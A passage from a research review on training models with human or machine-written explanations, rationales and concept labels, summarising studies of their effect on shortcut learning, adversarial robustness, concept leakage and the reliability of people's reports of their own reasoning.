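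Stacey and colleagues found these gains with about 550,000 training examples, so plentiful data does not always make rationales harmful. The harm may come from requiring the model to write them. In the same paper, a pipeline of four models that writes explanations before classifying was 1.0 point more accurate than BERT on data from the same source as the training data, but 0.9 points less accurate on MNLI. This is only weak evidence, because the pipeline also differs from BERT in other ways.

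### Why copying the teacher's marks exactly is the wrong aim

The attention loss, like many other methods, treats all marked words as equally important. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) tested this assumption on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions for which people had marked the sentences needed for each answer. BERT scored 68% when it saw the whole passage and 74% when it saw only the marked sentences. The marks therefore contained useful information, but the model would not have them for new passages, so it had to learn to predict them.

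Carton and colleagues damaged the human marks to see which errors in those predictions would matter. Removing about 40% of the marked words eliminated the benefit, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A model that predicts marks should therefore mark too many words rather than too few, which a loss that counts both kinds of error equally does not encourage.

Some marks were also misleading. The model got about a quarter of the examples wrong when it saw only the marked text, but it would have answered 27% of these correctly from the whole passage.

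Training a model to copy the marks and then answer from the marked words alone gave 67.0% accuracy, slightly worse than using no marks. The best version gave more weight to missed words, marked whole sentences and labelled the remaining text as unimportant instead of hiding it. It found 78% of the words people had marked, up from 53%, and answered 71.2% of questions correctly, 3 points better than BERT without marks. The gain was 1.3 points on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and an insignificant 0.4 on e-SNLI. Ignoring misleading marks during training did not help, perhaps because it left fewer examples.

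Carton and colleagues chose the best of up to 72 combinations of settings, so these figures may be somewhat too high. They also measured accuracy on ordinary test data. The best version still gets the text that labellers didn't mark, so it could use a shortcut there.

### New information or a restatement?

The studies disagree partly because some rationales give the model information it lacks, while others restate something it could have inferred. In the task with lists of numbers, the explanations supplied missing information, and accuracy rose by more than 35 points. A pretrained language model can probably infer without an explanation that a swimming dog is awake, which would explain why e-SNLI explanations add so little on ordinary test data.

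Restating what a model has already learned can still help if the model can fit the labels without using that knowledge. Ludan and colleagues had GPT-3 write the explanations itself, from ten human examples and the correct labels. Training on these explanations added 8.3 points on claim checking and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. The model therefore already had most of the knowledge in the human explanations. When trained without explanations, it learned to use the shortcut because the shortcut fitted every label.

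This also explains why the strength of the shortcut matters. In a test on e-SNLI, explanations began to help only when the correlation between shortcut and label exceeded 0.8. If both labels and both values of the shortcut are equally common, this means the shortcut agrees with the label on more than 90% of training examples. With a weaker shortcut, the model already learns from the exceptions that the shortcut is unreliable, and training it to write explanations has its own drawback.

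Part of the gain did not depend on the explanations being correct. When Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations between examples with the same label, accuracy still rose by 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 points with the correct explanations. They suggest that even irrelevant explanations may distract the model from the shortcut. The swapped explanations still matched the label, which may also be why they did less harm than the shuffled rationales in the other experiments.

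Some rationales mostly restate the label. Carton and colleagues' model, trained on inputs reduced to the words annotators had marked, classified nearly 100% of e-SNLI examples correctly. They attribute this to the annotators' instructions, which differed by label, so the choice of marked words revealed the label. A model can learn to reproduce such marks only if it can already predict the label.

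### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments also find that the benefit depends on the task. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to write a rationale before its answer. Another language model, GPT-3.5, wrote the training rationales, and the team kept only those that led to the right answer. Compared with training on labels alone, accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 datasets overall.

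This fits the distinction between rationales that add information and rationales that restate the input. A rationale for a mathematics problem contains intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to compute without writing them down. A simple classification task may have no intermediate results to supply. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 errors that the model made only after training with rationales. In 23 of them, the rationale only repeated the question, and in most of the others, the reasoning was wrong or did not address the question.

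When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless markers of the same length, the harm disappeared, so the rationales' content had caused it. Results on some tasks also got worse with a 13-billion-parameter model and with rationales from stronger language models. They measured accuracy and how well the models' confidence matched it, but not whether the models relied on shortcuts.

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to write explanations with their labels, then tested them on 19 unfamiliar datasets. Training on a small number of examples worked about as well as training on the full sets, and the choice of training set mattered more than its size. On HANS, OLMo scored 65.9 out of 100 after training on 128 examples per class from a fact-checking dataset, and 51.7 after training on the same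 number from e-SNLI. But the main comparisons do not include models trained on labels alone, and so cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the data.

Explanations can also go into a prompt, as part of a few worked examples, without changing the model's parameters. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that swapping explanations between examples of the same task sometimes did only modest harm. Ludan and colleagues had found much the same in training. Explanations from a different domain consistently lowered accuracy compared with faithful ones, though the models still answered many questions correctly.

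## Does the information protect against deliberate attacks?

Ma and Ying argued that an active teacher can protect against adversarial perturbations, but most experiments on explanation supervision test robustness to shortcut shift. A model that has learned from an outline of a bird to ignore the photograph's background can still fail when an attacker alters the bird's pixels.

### Misleading sentences

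In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), Chen, He and colleagues tested text models that work in two stages. The first stage selects part of the text as a rationale, and the second predicts the answer from that part alone. If the first stage leaves out whatever an attacker has inserted, the second stage doesn't receive it.

The attacks inserted a sentence into each test text. Random words or a random sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points. The strongest attack imitated the question. For example, when the question was where Super Bowl 50 took place, the inserted sentence was "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago."

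On three of their five datasets, they also trained models with marks on the sentences that contained the evidence. People marked these sentences for FEVER and MultiRC, while for SQuAD, another reading-comprehension dataset, the marked sentence was the one that contained the answer. The table gives scores before and after the strongest attack, measured as accuracy for FEVER and MultiRC and as overlap with the correct answer for SQuAD.

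| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, labels only | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Whole text, with marks | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Two stages, labels only | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Two stages, with marks | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

The marks improved the two-stage model's score on ordinary text by 2.4 to 9.4 points but did not protect it against attacks, under which it did no better than the version without them. Chen and colleagues stress that the marks made the drop under attack larger, but that is mainly because the model started from a higher score.

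The reason is that the model trained with marks had learned what evidence looks like, and the inserted sentence closely resembled evidence. This is clearest on FEVER, with the attack at the start of the text. The model trained with marks selected the real evidence in 88% of texts, compared with 66% for the model trained without them, but it also selected the inserted sentence in 88% of texts, compared with 56%.

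Chen and colleagues got better results with a different kind of information. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into training texts and trained the first stage not to select them. Accuracy on attacked FEVER texts rose from 81.4% to 86.1% with marks and from 82.6% to 87.0% without marks. This required no annotation, because they already knew the inserted sentences were irrelevant.

Selecting a rationale did not always help, even without marks. On beer reviews, the attack reduced the whole-text model's accuracy from 93.8% to 59.5%, but the two-stage model's only from 93.8% to 88.0%. On hotel reviews, the two-stage model's accuracy fell further, from 94.0% to 59.3%, while the whole-text model's fell from 99.5% to 79.3%. The two-stage model's first stage almost always selected the words "dirty" and "clean" in hotel reviews, even in a sentence about a car.

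These attacks were also fairly weak, since they were the same for every model. Chen and colleagues expected that attacks using a model's own gradients would probably break all the models. The scores in the table average over insertions at the start and end of the text, but a real attacker would choose the position that lowered the score more. For the two-stage SQuAD model without marks, that was the start, where it scored 40.9 rather than 72.1.

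### Smoothing without a teacher

Attacks on image models usually follow the gradient of the loss. For a small change δ,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x),$$

so an attacker with a Euclidean budget ε can raise the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient. Making the whole gradient smaller should therefore help, whichever features the teacher uses.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with the loss

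$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f(x), y\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

This resembles the earlier penalty of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, but it covers every feature, not just those a teacher has marked as irrelevant. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can raise the loss by 0.5. If the teacher marks the second feature as irrelevant and training removes its gradient, the attacker can still raise the loss by 0.3. Halving both components of the original gradient instead limits the increase to 0.25, without any information from the teacher.

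On three datasets of small images of digits and letters, networks trained with this penalty strongly resisted attacks designed against other networks. For large perturbations, they generally did better than adversarially trained networks. They were still vulnerable to attacks designed against themselves.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people to judge altered digits that a network had misread. For handwritten digits, people chose the network's wrong answer as the most plausible for 16.4% of the images that fooled the smoothed network and 2.0% of those that fooled an ordinary one. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was small, but it suggests that attacks can become more meaningful to people even when the network is given no information about how people decide. Experiments that test whether human marks have this effect should therefore include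 a network with general smoothing as a control.

### Models that use the same regions as people

In the online game ClickMe, a person reveals parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object, while a neural network tries to name it from those parts. The clicks produced maps of important regions for 196,499 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, trained networks to match these maps. Their "neural harmonizer" adds this term to the loss:

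$$\lambda \sum_i \big\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\|_2.$$

Here g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map. P_i blurs and shrinks a map to scale i, so the comparison covers both fine detail and broad regions. z rescales each map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the values above the mean.

For a vision transformer, agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people, and accuracy improved too. Fel and colleagues did not attack the harmonized networks, but Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) did so in *Adversarial Alignment*. They measured the average size of the smallest successful attack and how closely the altered pixels matched the ClickMe maps.

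Linsley and colleagues found that harmonizing improved both measures, making successful attacks larger and moving them towards features that people use, such as a monkey's face. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the average successful attack had a Euclidean length of 14.69 after harmonizing and 23.95 after adversarial training, but the harmonized version was 14% more accurate on ordinary images.

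The change in location is weaker evidence than it seems. The attack followed the network's gradients for only three steps, and harmonizing had trained those gradients to be large where people click, so the attack was likely to move there. A search this short can also miss smaller attacks that work. Linsley and colleagues argue that an attack on the monkey's face would affect people too, which would make it less useful to the attacker, but they did not test this by showing people the attacked images.

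Networks can also become harder to attack without relying on the image regions that people use. Across the 283 networks that Linsley and colleagues compared, more accurate ones generally took larger attacks to fool (a rank correlation of 0.70). But the attacks on more accurate networks matched the ClickMe maps less well, and for the most accurate network the correlation with the maps was slightly negative.

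Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 vision models with AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks, including one that does not need the model's gradients. On average, similarity to brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, and similarity to human behaviour at most 7.1%. Many individual behavioural measures were associated with lower robustness at the larger attack sizes. A preference for shape over texture was among the best predictors.

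These models had not been trained on ClickMe maps, so the result does not rule out a benefit from harmonizing, but it is evidence against assuming that a more human-like model is harder to attack. Hoak and colleagues also left out seven models with a first stage based on the visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suspect that earlier work overestimated the robustness of these models, whose design interferes with the gradients that attackers use.

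### Matching the teacher's internal units

*Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* uses a neural network as the teacher, so the teacher's internal units can be compared with the student's. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive. The paper proves that, in two-layer networks after idealised training, student units match the teacher's, but only in the directions in which the training inputs vary.

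Suppose a teacher unit computes x₁ + 2x₂, and x₃ is 0 in every training input. A student unit that computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₃ gives the same output on all the training data. If an attacker changes x₃ by 0.1, the student's output changes by 0.5 while the teacher's stays the same. This is much like Ma and Ying's explanation, applied to a single unit.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, students whose units matched the teacher's more closely were also more robust. One comparison was between students trained on the teacher's labels and students trained on its logits, the raw scores for all ten categories, which contain more information about each image. After 300 passes through the data, students trained on labels agreed with the teacher on 25.8% of attacked images, and those trained on logits agreed on 62.8%.

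This is one of the largest gains from teacher information in any test with deliberate attacks, and it required no new images. But a person cannot give ten exact scores for every photograph. The student also had almost the same design as the teacher, which probably made it easier to match the teacher's units. And a student that agrees with this teacher may not agree with a person, because the teacher's answers are correct by definition in this experiment.

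The teacher could also label attacked images. In a separate test against several attacks, a student trained on logits for ordinary images agreed with the teacher on 74.4% of images under the strongest ℓ∞ attack. Adversarial training in which the teacher labelled the altered images raised this to 88.2%. Here the student gained robustness from labels on well-chosen inputs, which a passive teacher can provide.

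### What adversarial training assumes about the teacher

A person cannot label every altered image that adversarial training generates. The usual method therefore gives each one the label of the original, which assumes that

$$T(x+\delta) = T(x) \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

This assumption is information about the teacher. Labels on ordinary images do not show whether a small change would alter the teacher's answer, so researchers supply that knowledge when they choose the type and size of change. The assumption is a single statement about the whole task, like "only the lungs matter", but it is much easier to use because a computer can generate the extra examples without any marks.

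The statement can be false, for example when the teacher judges whether a number close to zero is positive. It can also be insufficient, as in Ma and Ying's example with two corners. There, the student's wrong boundary already withstands changes of up to 0.7 to the training inputs, so adversarial training against changes of that size would not necessarily move it.

Marks on a photograph have the opposite limitation. They can show that the background is irrelevant, however much it changes, but not that a slightly altered bird should keep its label. The two kinds of information cover different inputs, so combining them could in principle help.

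### Do marks add anything to adversarial training?

In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a loss that pushes the network's heat map towards a guide map. Their default guide was a greyscale copy of the image, so it contained no information about how a person decides. They tested the method on eight sets of photographs, against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2% of its range.

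Removing the guide improved accuracy under attack on five of the eight sets, made no difference on one, and lowered it by less than a point on the other two. The largest difference was on photographs from a wildlife camera, where accuracy was 62.4% without the guide and 55.3% with it. Removing adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack far more. On photographs from another camera, it fell from 42.4% to 4.4%, close to the 3.6% of an ordinary network.

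When they used guides made by people, accuracy on unfamiliar collections of photographs improved, in one case from 46.6% to 56.8%. They tested those guides only on this kind of shift, not against deliberate attacks.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*. They assembled outlines of object parts, such as heads and tails, for 100 images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the work. A model trained on these outlines then marked the parts in the rest of the training images. The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-50 to predict the parts as well as the category, using small extra layers that they removed afterwards. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same network trained without part labels. Both networks trained only against the first attack in the table, and AutoAttack generated all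 the test attacks.

| Test images | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with parts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| Each pixel value changed by up to 4/255 of its range | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Each pixel value changed by up to 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| Total change limited (ℓ1 up to 75) | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Euclidean length limited (ℓ2 up to 2) | 21.6% | 24.3% |

The parts helped against every attack without lowering ordinary accuracy, but the gains were only 1 to 2.7 points. By comparison, adversarial training alone added 61 points in Crawford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. The gains from the parts also depended on the machine-made outlines. With only human-made outlines, accuracy at 4/255 was 33.0%, worse than with no parts, perhaps because the network overfitted the annotated images.

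The ResNet-50 version with parts was more robust than five earlier adversarially trained ResNet-50s. But it misclassified about three in five attacked images when the permitted change was 4/255, and more than four in five when it was 8/255.

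## What if the feature cannot be pointed at, or the labeller is wrong about it?

An outline or a highlight cannot isolate a feature that has no specific location in the input, such as a colour cast over a whole photograph. The teacher can still describe the relevant features in words, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". But this only helps if the teacher knows which features are relevant, and people can be mistaken about what they base their judgements on.

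### Predicting named concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict a list of named concepts and then to predict the label from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Here g turns the input x into k concept scores, and f turns the scores into a label. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Every training example needs a value for each concept, but the network predicts these values for new inputs.

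Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from their true values.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, with the loss

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x), c_j\big),$$

where c_j is the true value of concept j, L_Y and L_C measure the errors in labels and concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts matter.

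For the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed about a quarter of the data to match an ordinary network. A person can also correct a concept that the network gets wrong. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

To test robustness, Koh and colleagues cut birds of 200 species out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. In testing, they shuffled which backgrounds went with which species. The concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The first column below comes from separate networks trained and tested on the original photographs.

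| Training | Error, original photographs | Error, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck helped because many species share each concept. Black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, so the background predicted wing colour much less reliably than it predicted species. The protection therefore depends on how well the shortcut predicts the concepts. If every black-winged species had appeared over water, water would have predicted black wings. Koh and colleagues say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

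Even with the bottleneck, the networks misidentified nearly half of the birds. The comparison also left out a network that learns to predict the concepts as a side task without basing its answer on those predictions, so some of the gain may come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck.

### When a concept score carries extra information

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose two equally common species both have a crest, but one always appears against water and the other against land. The concept "crest" has the value 1 for both, so a classifier given only that value could not exceed 50% accuracy. But g could output 0.9 against water and 0.7 against land, and f could learn to tell these scores apart and reach 100% accuracy.

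This is called concept leakage, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a model has beyond what the true concepts allow:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_f - \text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\; 0).$$

In the example, Λ is 50 percentage points. If the backgrounds swap, accuracy falls to 0%, but the network still correctly predicts a crest on every bird, so checking only its concepts would not reveal the problem.

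*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to these graded scores. Rounding them to 0 or 1, or training f on true concept values as the independent version does, would destroy the code in the example. The independent version did no better than the joint one on the shuffled backgrounds, which suggests that leakage did little harm there. Other remedies are weaker. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that leakage persists even when g is trained without the labels, and when the bottleneck has spare, unnamed dimensions to hold the extra information.

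Leakage can also prevent corrections from helping. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in joint training on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

Stopping leakage can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a list of concepts is often incomplete and the extra information helps make up for what is missing. Many newer designs therefore allow leakage on purpose, for instance by representing each concept as a long list of numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested such models on altered inputs. When the images had mild random noise, a person could correct every concept and the model would still be much less accurate than on clean images, because the extra information from the noisy image stayed in the bottleneck. Plain bottlenecks did not have this problem,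 since correcting all their concepts replaces everything that f receives.

Their remedy gives each concept a fixed part, which is the same for every input, and a variable part r(x), which carries the extra information:

$$c(x) = \bar{c} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p})\big)\, r(x).$$

H is the entropy of the predicted probability p̂ that the concept is present. It is 1 when p̂ is 0.5 and close to 0 when the network is nearly certain. At p̂ = 0.99 the variable part keeps 92% of its strength, at 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it disappears. Weakening the variable part in this way improved accuracy on changed inputs, with and without corrections, but it relies on the network becoming less certain when its inputs change. The network might stay just as certain when it sees a clearly visible crest against the wrong background.

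Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats some of it as benign. Robustness to shortcut shift depends on whether the leaked information includes the shortcut.

### Asking people what the data leave out

A bottleneck requires someone to list the relevant concepts in advance. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, asked people about variables that nobody had recorded. In one of their examples, a model learns to predict heart disease from obesity and then goes into use at a clinic full of former smokers, who are often thin but at high risk. If c stands for smoking, the chance of disease given both obesity and smoking is the same in both places:

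$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x, c) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x, c).$$

Only the mix of people has changed, so a model that does well on every plausible mix should also do well at the clinic. The method has three steps:

1. Show people a training input with its label, and ask what else might explain the label.
2. Convert the written answers into vectors, so that similar answers lie close together.
3. Train the model to minimise its loss on the worst group Q that makes up at least a share α of the training data:

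$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c) \sim Q}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid x, c\big] \Big].$$

The inner average is essential because it makes a group count as bad only if the model does badly on similar inputs with similar explanations. Without it, the worst group would be the examples that the model gets wrong, whether or not they had anything in common. The finished model takes only x as input, so nobody has to annotate new inputs.

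Srivastava and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression on 4,000 handwritten digits. About a tenth of the training images were upside down and another tenth had a part missing, while all the test images were upside down. Crowdworkers saw each training image with its label and wrote what they thought had happened to it. They needed the label because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

| Training | Accuracy on upside-down digits |
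|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43% |
| Worst case, no descriptions | 41–43% |
| Worst case, shuffled descriptions | 42% |
| Worst case, people's descriptions | 48% |
| Worst case, true transformation | 52% |

The descriptions gave more than half the gain that the true variable would have given. But the workers had a useful hint, because the question asked which "transformation" had occurred.

In a second task, the model had to predict which police stops in New York led to an arrest. It was trained mostly on stops in Manhattan and tested on stops in Brooklyn. This time nobody told the workers that location was the missing variable, and they wrote about drug dealing or racism instead. Accuracy still rose from 60.5% to 62%, and shuffled answers gave no gain.

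Srivastava and colleagues explain this by showing that the workers' answers contained information about location. A classifier guessed the borough correctly for 61.3% of stops from the police officers' observations and for 64.8% when it also had the workers' answers. But the workers had seen whether each stop led to an arrest, and adding only that label to the officers' observations gave 65.9%. The answers may therefore have reflected the label more than any insight into location.

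### Do people know what they use?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known argument that people often do not know what influenced their judgments. It describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers were asked which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

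A study by Nisbett and Bellows, also reported in the article, measured such errors more fully. Participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. The table shows how well the participants' reports correlated with the real effects and with the observers' guesses.

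| Rating | Reports and real effects | Reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by applying a shared theory about what would normally cause such a judgement, rather than by examining how they decided. Their reports are accurate when the theory happens to fit, as it did for judgements of intelligence.

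They acknowledged that this evidence was limited because they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could report fairly accurately how much weight they gave to different indicators, probably because their training had taught them which weights to use.

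Later work has weakened the general conclusion. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have caused the shoppers' choices. The shoppers may have compared the stockings from left to right, in which case they were correct to deny that position itself mattered. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study shows at most that people were unaware of what caused their decision process, not that they were unaware of the process itself. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data also found signs that participants had some access to their reasons.

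*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest new evidence. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all of their choices and could earn money for accuracy, which is the comparison Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Only 40% of participants weighed all the attributes, although older studies had assumed that everyone does. The rest used shortcuts such as looking at a single attribute.

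People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. The standardised link between the simplifying rules they reported and those they seemed to have used was only 0.22 to 0.27. A teacher may therefore be more reliable about which features count than about the type of rule, which Ma and Ying's parity theorem requires. The experiment also gave participants a list of nine attributes to rate, whereas a person labelling photographs has no such list and may not think of the feature that matters.

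### What the teacher does and what ought to count

"I go by the shape" can describe what the teacher does or say what ought to count. The two differ when, for example, a manager who labels job applicants as suitable or unsuitable says that only their qualifications matter but is also swayed by their looks. A student that goes only by qualifications will disagree with some of the manager's labels. Under Ma and Ying's definition, those disagreements are errors because the student has to match the teacher, even though they are corrections by the manager's own standard.

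The methods differ in which kind of statement they need.

| Method | What the teacher has to get right |
|---|---|
| Ma and Ying's active teacher | How the teacher really decides |
| Gradient penalties, perturbations and blanked backgrounds | What ought not to affect the label |
| Contrast examples | That the marked phrase supports the label |
| Concept bottleneck | Which concepts settle the label, and their value in each example |
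| Worst-case training over missing variables | Explanations that group examples much as the real variable would |

Only the first kind of statement requires teachers to report their own thinking accurately, so Nisbett and Wilson's findings are a bigger problem for the theory than for the practice. The two kinds of statement also agree in many technical fields. Koh and colleagues recommend bottlenecks for tasks that experts define by standard concepts, and the radiologists who graded the knees based their grades directly on concepts such as bone spurs. Nisbett and Wilson expect people's reports to be accurate under these conditions.

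Labellers can also describe the model's mistakes instead of their own thinking. In *Clarify* (2024), 26 non-experts spent a few minutes looking at a model's errors and describing what it had got wrong. Retraining with their descriptions raised accuracy on the worst group by 17.1% on average. Another approach is to record what labellers do without asking them to explain it. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) trains image classifiers on signals that labellers produce unintentionally as they work, which can be collected at no extra cost. These records don't depend on labellers' memory, but they would include any bad habits the labellers have.

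### How fast does the benefit fall?

Models trained with completely shuffled or random rationales have mostly done no better than models trained on labels alone, and often worse. Srivastava and colleagues also tested partial errors by shuffling between 2% and 75% of the workers' answers. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as more answers were shuffled, in both tasks (R² of 0.89 for the digits and 0.91 for the police stops). If the line for the digits runs from 48% with no shuffling to 42% with full shuffling, accuracy drops by about 0.6 points for each tenth of the answers shuffled. The model would then still beat ordinary training until about five in six answers were shuffled.

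For concepts, Koh and colleagues derived a formula for a simple case in which everything is linear and the errors are random. There are d input features and k concepts, and s is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the labels. They compared how far each model's error exceeds the lowest possible error. As the amount of data grows,

$$\frac{\text{excess error with an independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without one}} \leq \frac{k/d + s}{1 + s}.$$

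For 10 concepts and 100 input features, this gives:

| Concept noise relative to label noise (s) | Limit on the ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.92 |

The bottleneck loses most of its benefit once the concepts are much noisier than the labels, but it never does worse than the standard model. This is reassuring only if the errors are random and the new data comes from the same source. A rule that is wrong in the same way for every example can exclude the best model, no matter how much data there is.

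People's mistakes about their reasons are systematic. In the study of the job applicant, participants and observers made nearly the same errors because they shared the same theories about what influences a judgment. Averaging several annotators' answers removes random errors but keeps shared ones, so experiments with shuffled rationales, whose errors are random, probably understate the harm from mistaken rationales.

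The bird data contain this kind of systematic error. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows had black wings in the data, they marked every crow as having black wings. As *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out, some images therefore have labels for features that are not visible, such as the chest of a bird facing away. A network can fit such a label only by inferring the feature from something else. Measuring concept accuracy would not expose this, because the test labels come from the same vote. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021), attribution methods suggested that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, although these methods can misrepresent what a network relies on.

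### Rationales and concepts written by a model

Because annotation is expensive, researchers increasingly have a model write the explanations. In the experiments on text, these sometimes worked nearly as well as human explanations and sometimes lowered accuracy.

*No Need for Explanations* (2025) tested how much human guidance a model needs to write good rationales. Language models saw pairs of wrong and right answers and had to explain what was wrong with a new answer. Some prompts also included example rationales. Human judges, who did not know which prompt had produced each rationale, scored 100 of each kind, and the average scores with and without examples differed by only 0.03. Most rationales from a third prompt, which asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, got the lowest possible score. The right and wrong answers were therefore enough for the models to reconstruct a good explanation.

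Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, a model that does this is given the input and the label and supplies a reason that would normally connect them. That reason can be very useful as a statement of what ought to count, especially where textbooks agree on the answer. But it gives no information about a particular labeller who decides in an unusual way, and if the labels follow a shortcut, the model may produce a plausible but false reason for them.

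Machine-made marks can also be useful without resembling human ones. *AutoCAD* (2022) had a model pick out the decisive words in the sentence pairs of e-SNLI. The model's choices only partly matched people's (F1 of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement), but hiding the words it chose during training lowered accuracy much more than hiding other words, including on unfamiliar and deliberately difficult test sets.

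For images, a model trained on both pictures and text can supply the concept values that a bottleneck needs, and the method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues accepts these values in place of human ones. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes how a bottleneck built on a large pretrained model can still fail. A change in image quality alone may alter the concept scores, or the final classifier may fail when the concepts occur in new combinations. The bottleneck may also lack a concept that the new data require, in which case no classifier built on its concepts can perform as well as before.

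## Can a language model be told what lies behind its training examples?

Ma and Ying imagined a teacher who says "classify by shape", but they still had to design a filter to erase the misleading texture. Hase and Bansal expected a language model to have already learned from ordinary text how to use an explanation. If so, it may not need such a filter. Since late 2025, researchers have tried putting the explanation in documents the model trains on beforehand, in the example answers, and in the prompt (the text the model responds to) during training.

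These experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a model already trained on a large body of general text. Most of the labels are whole written responses.

### Two reasons for the same cheese

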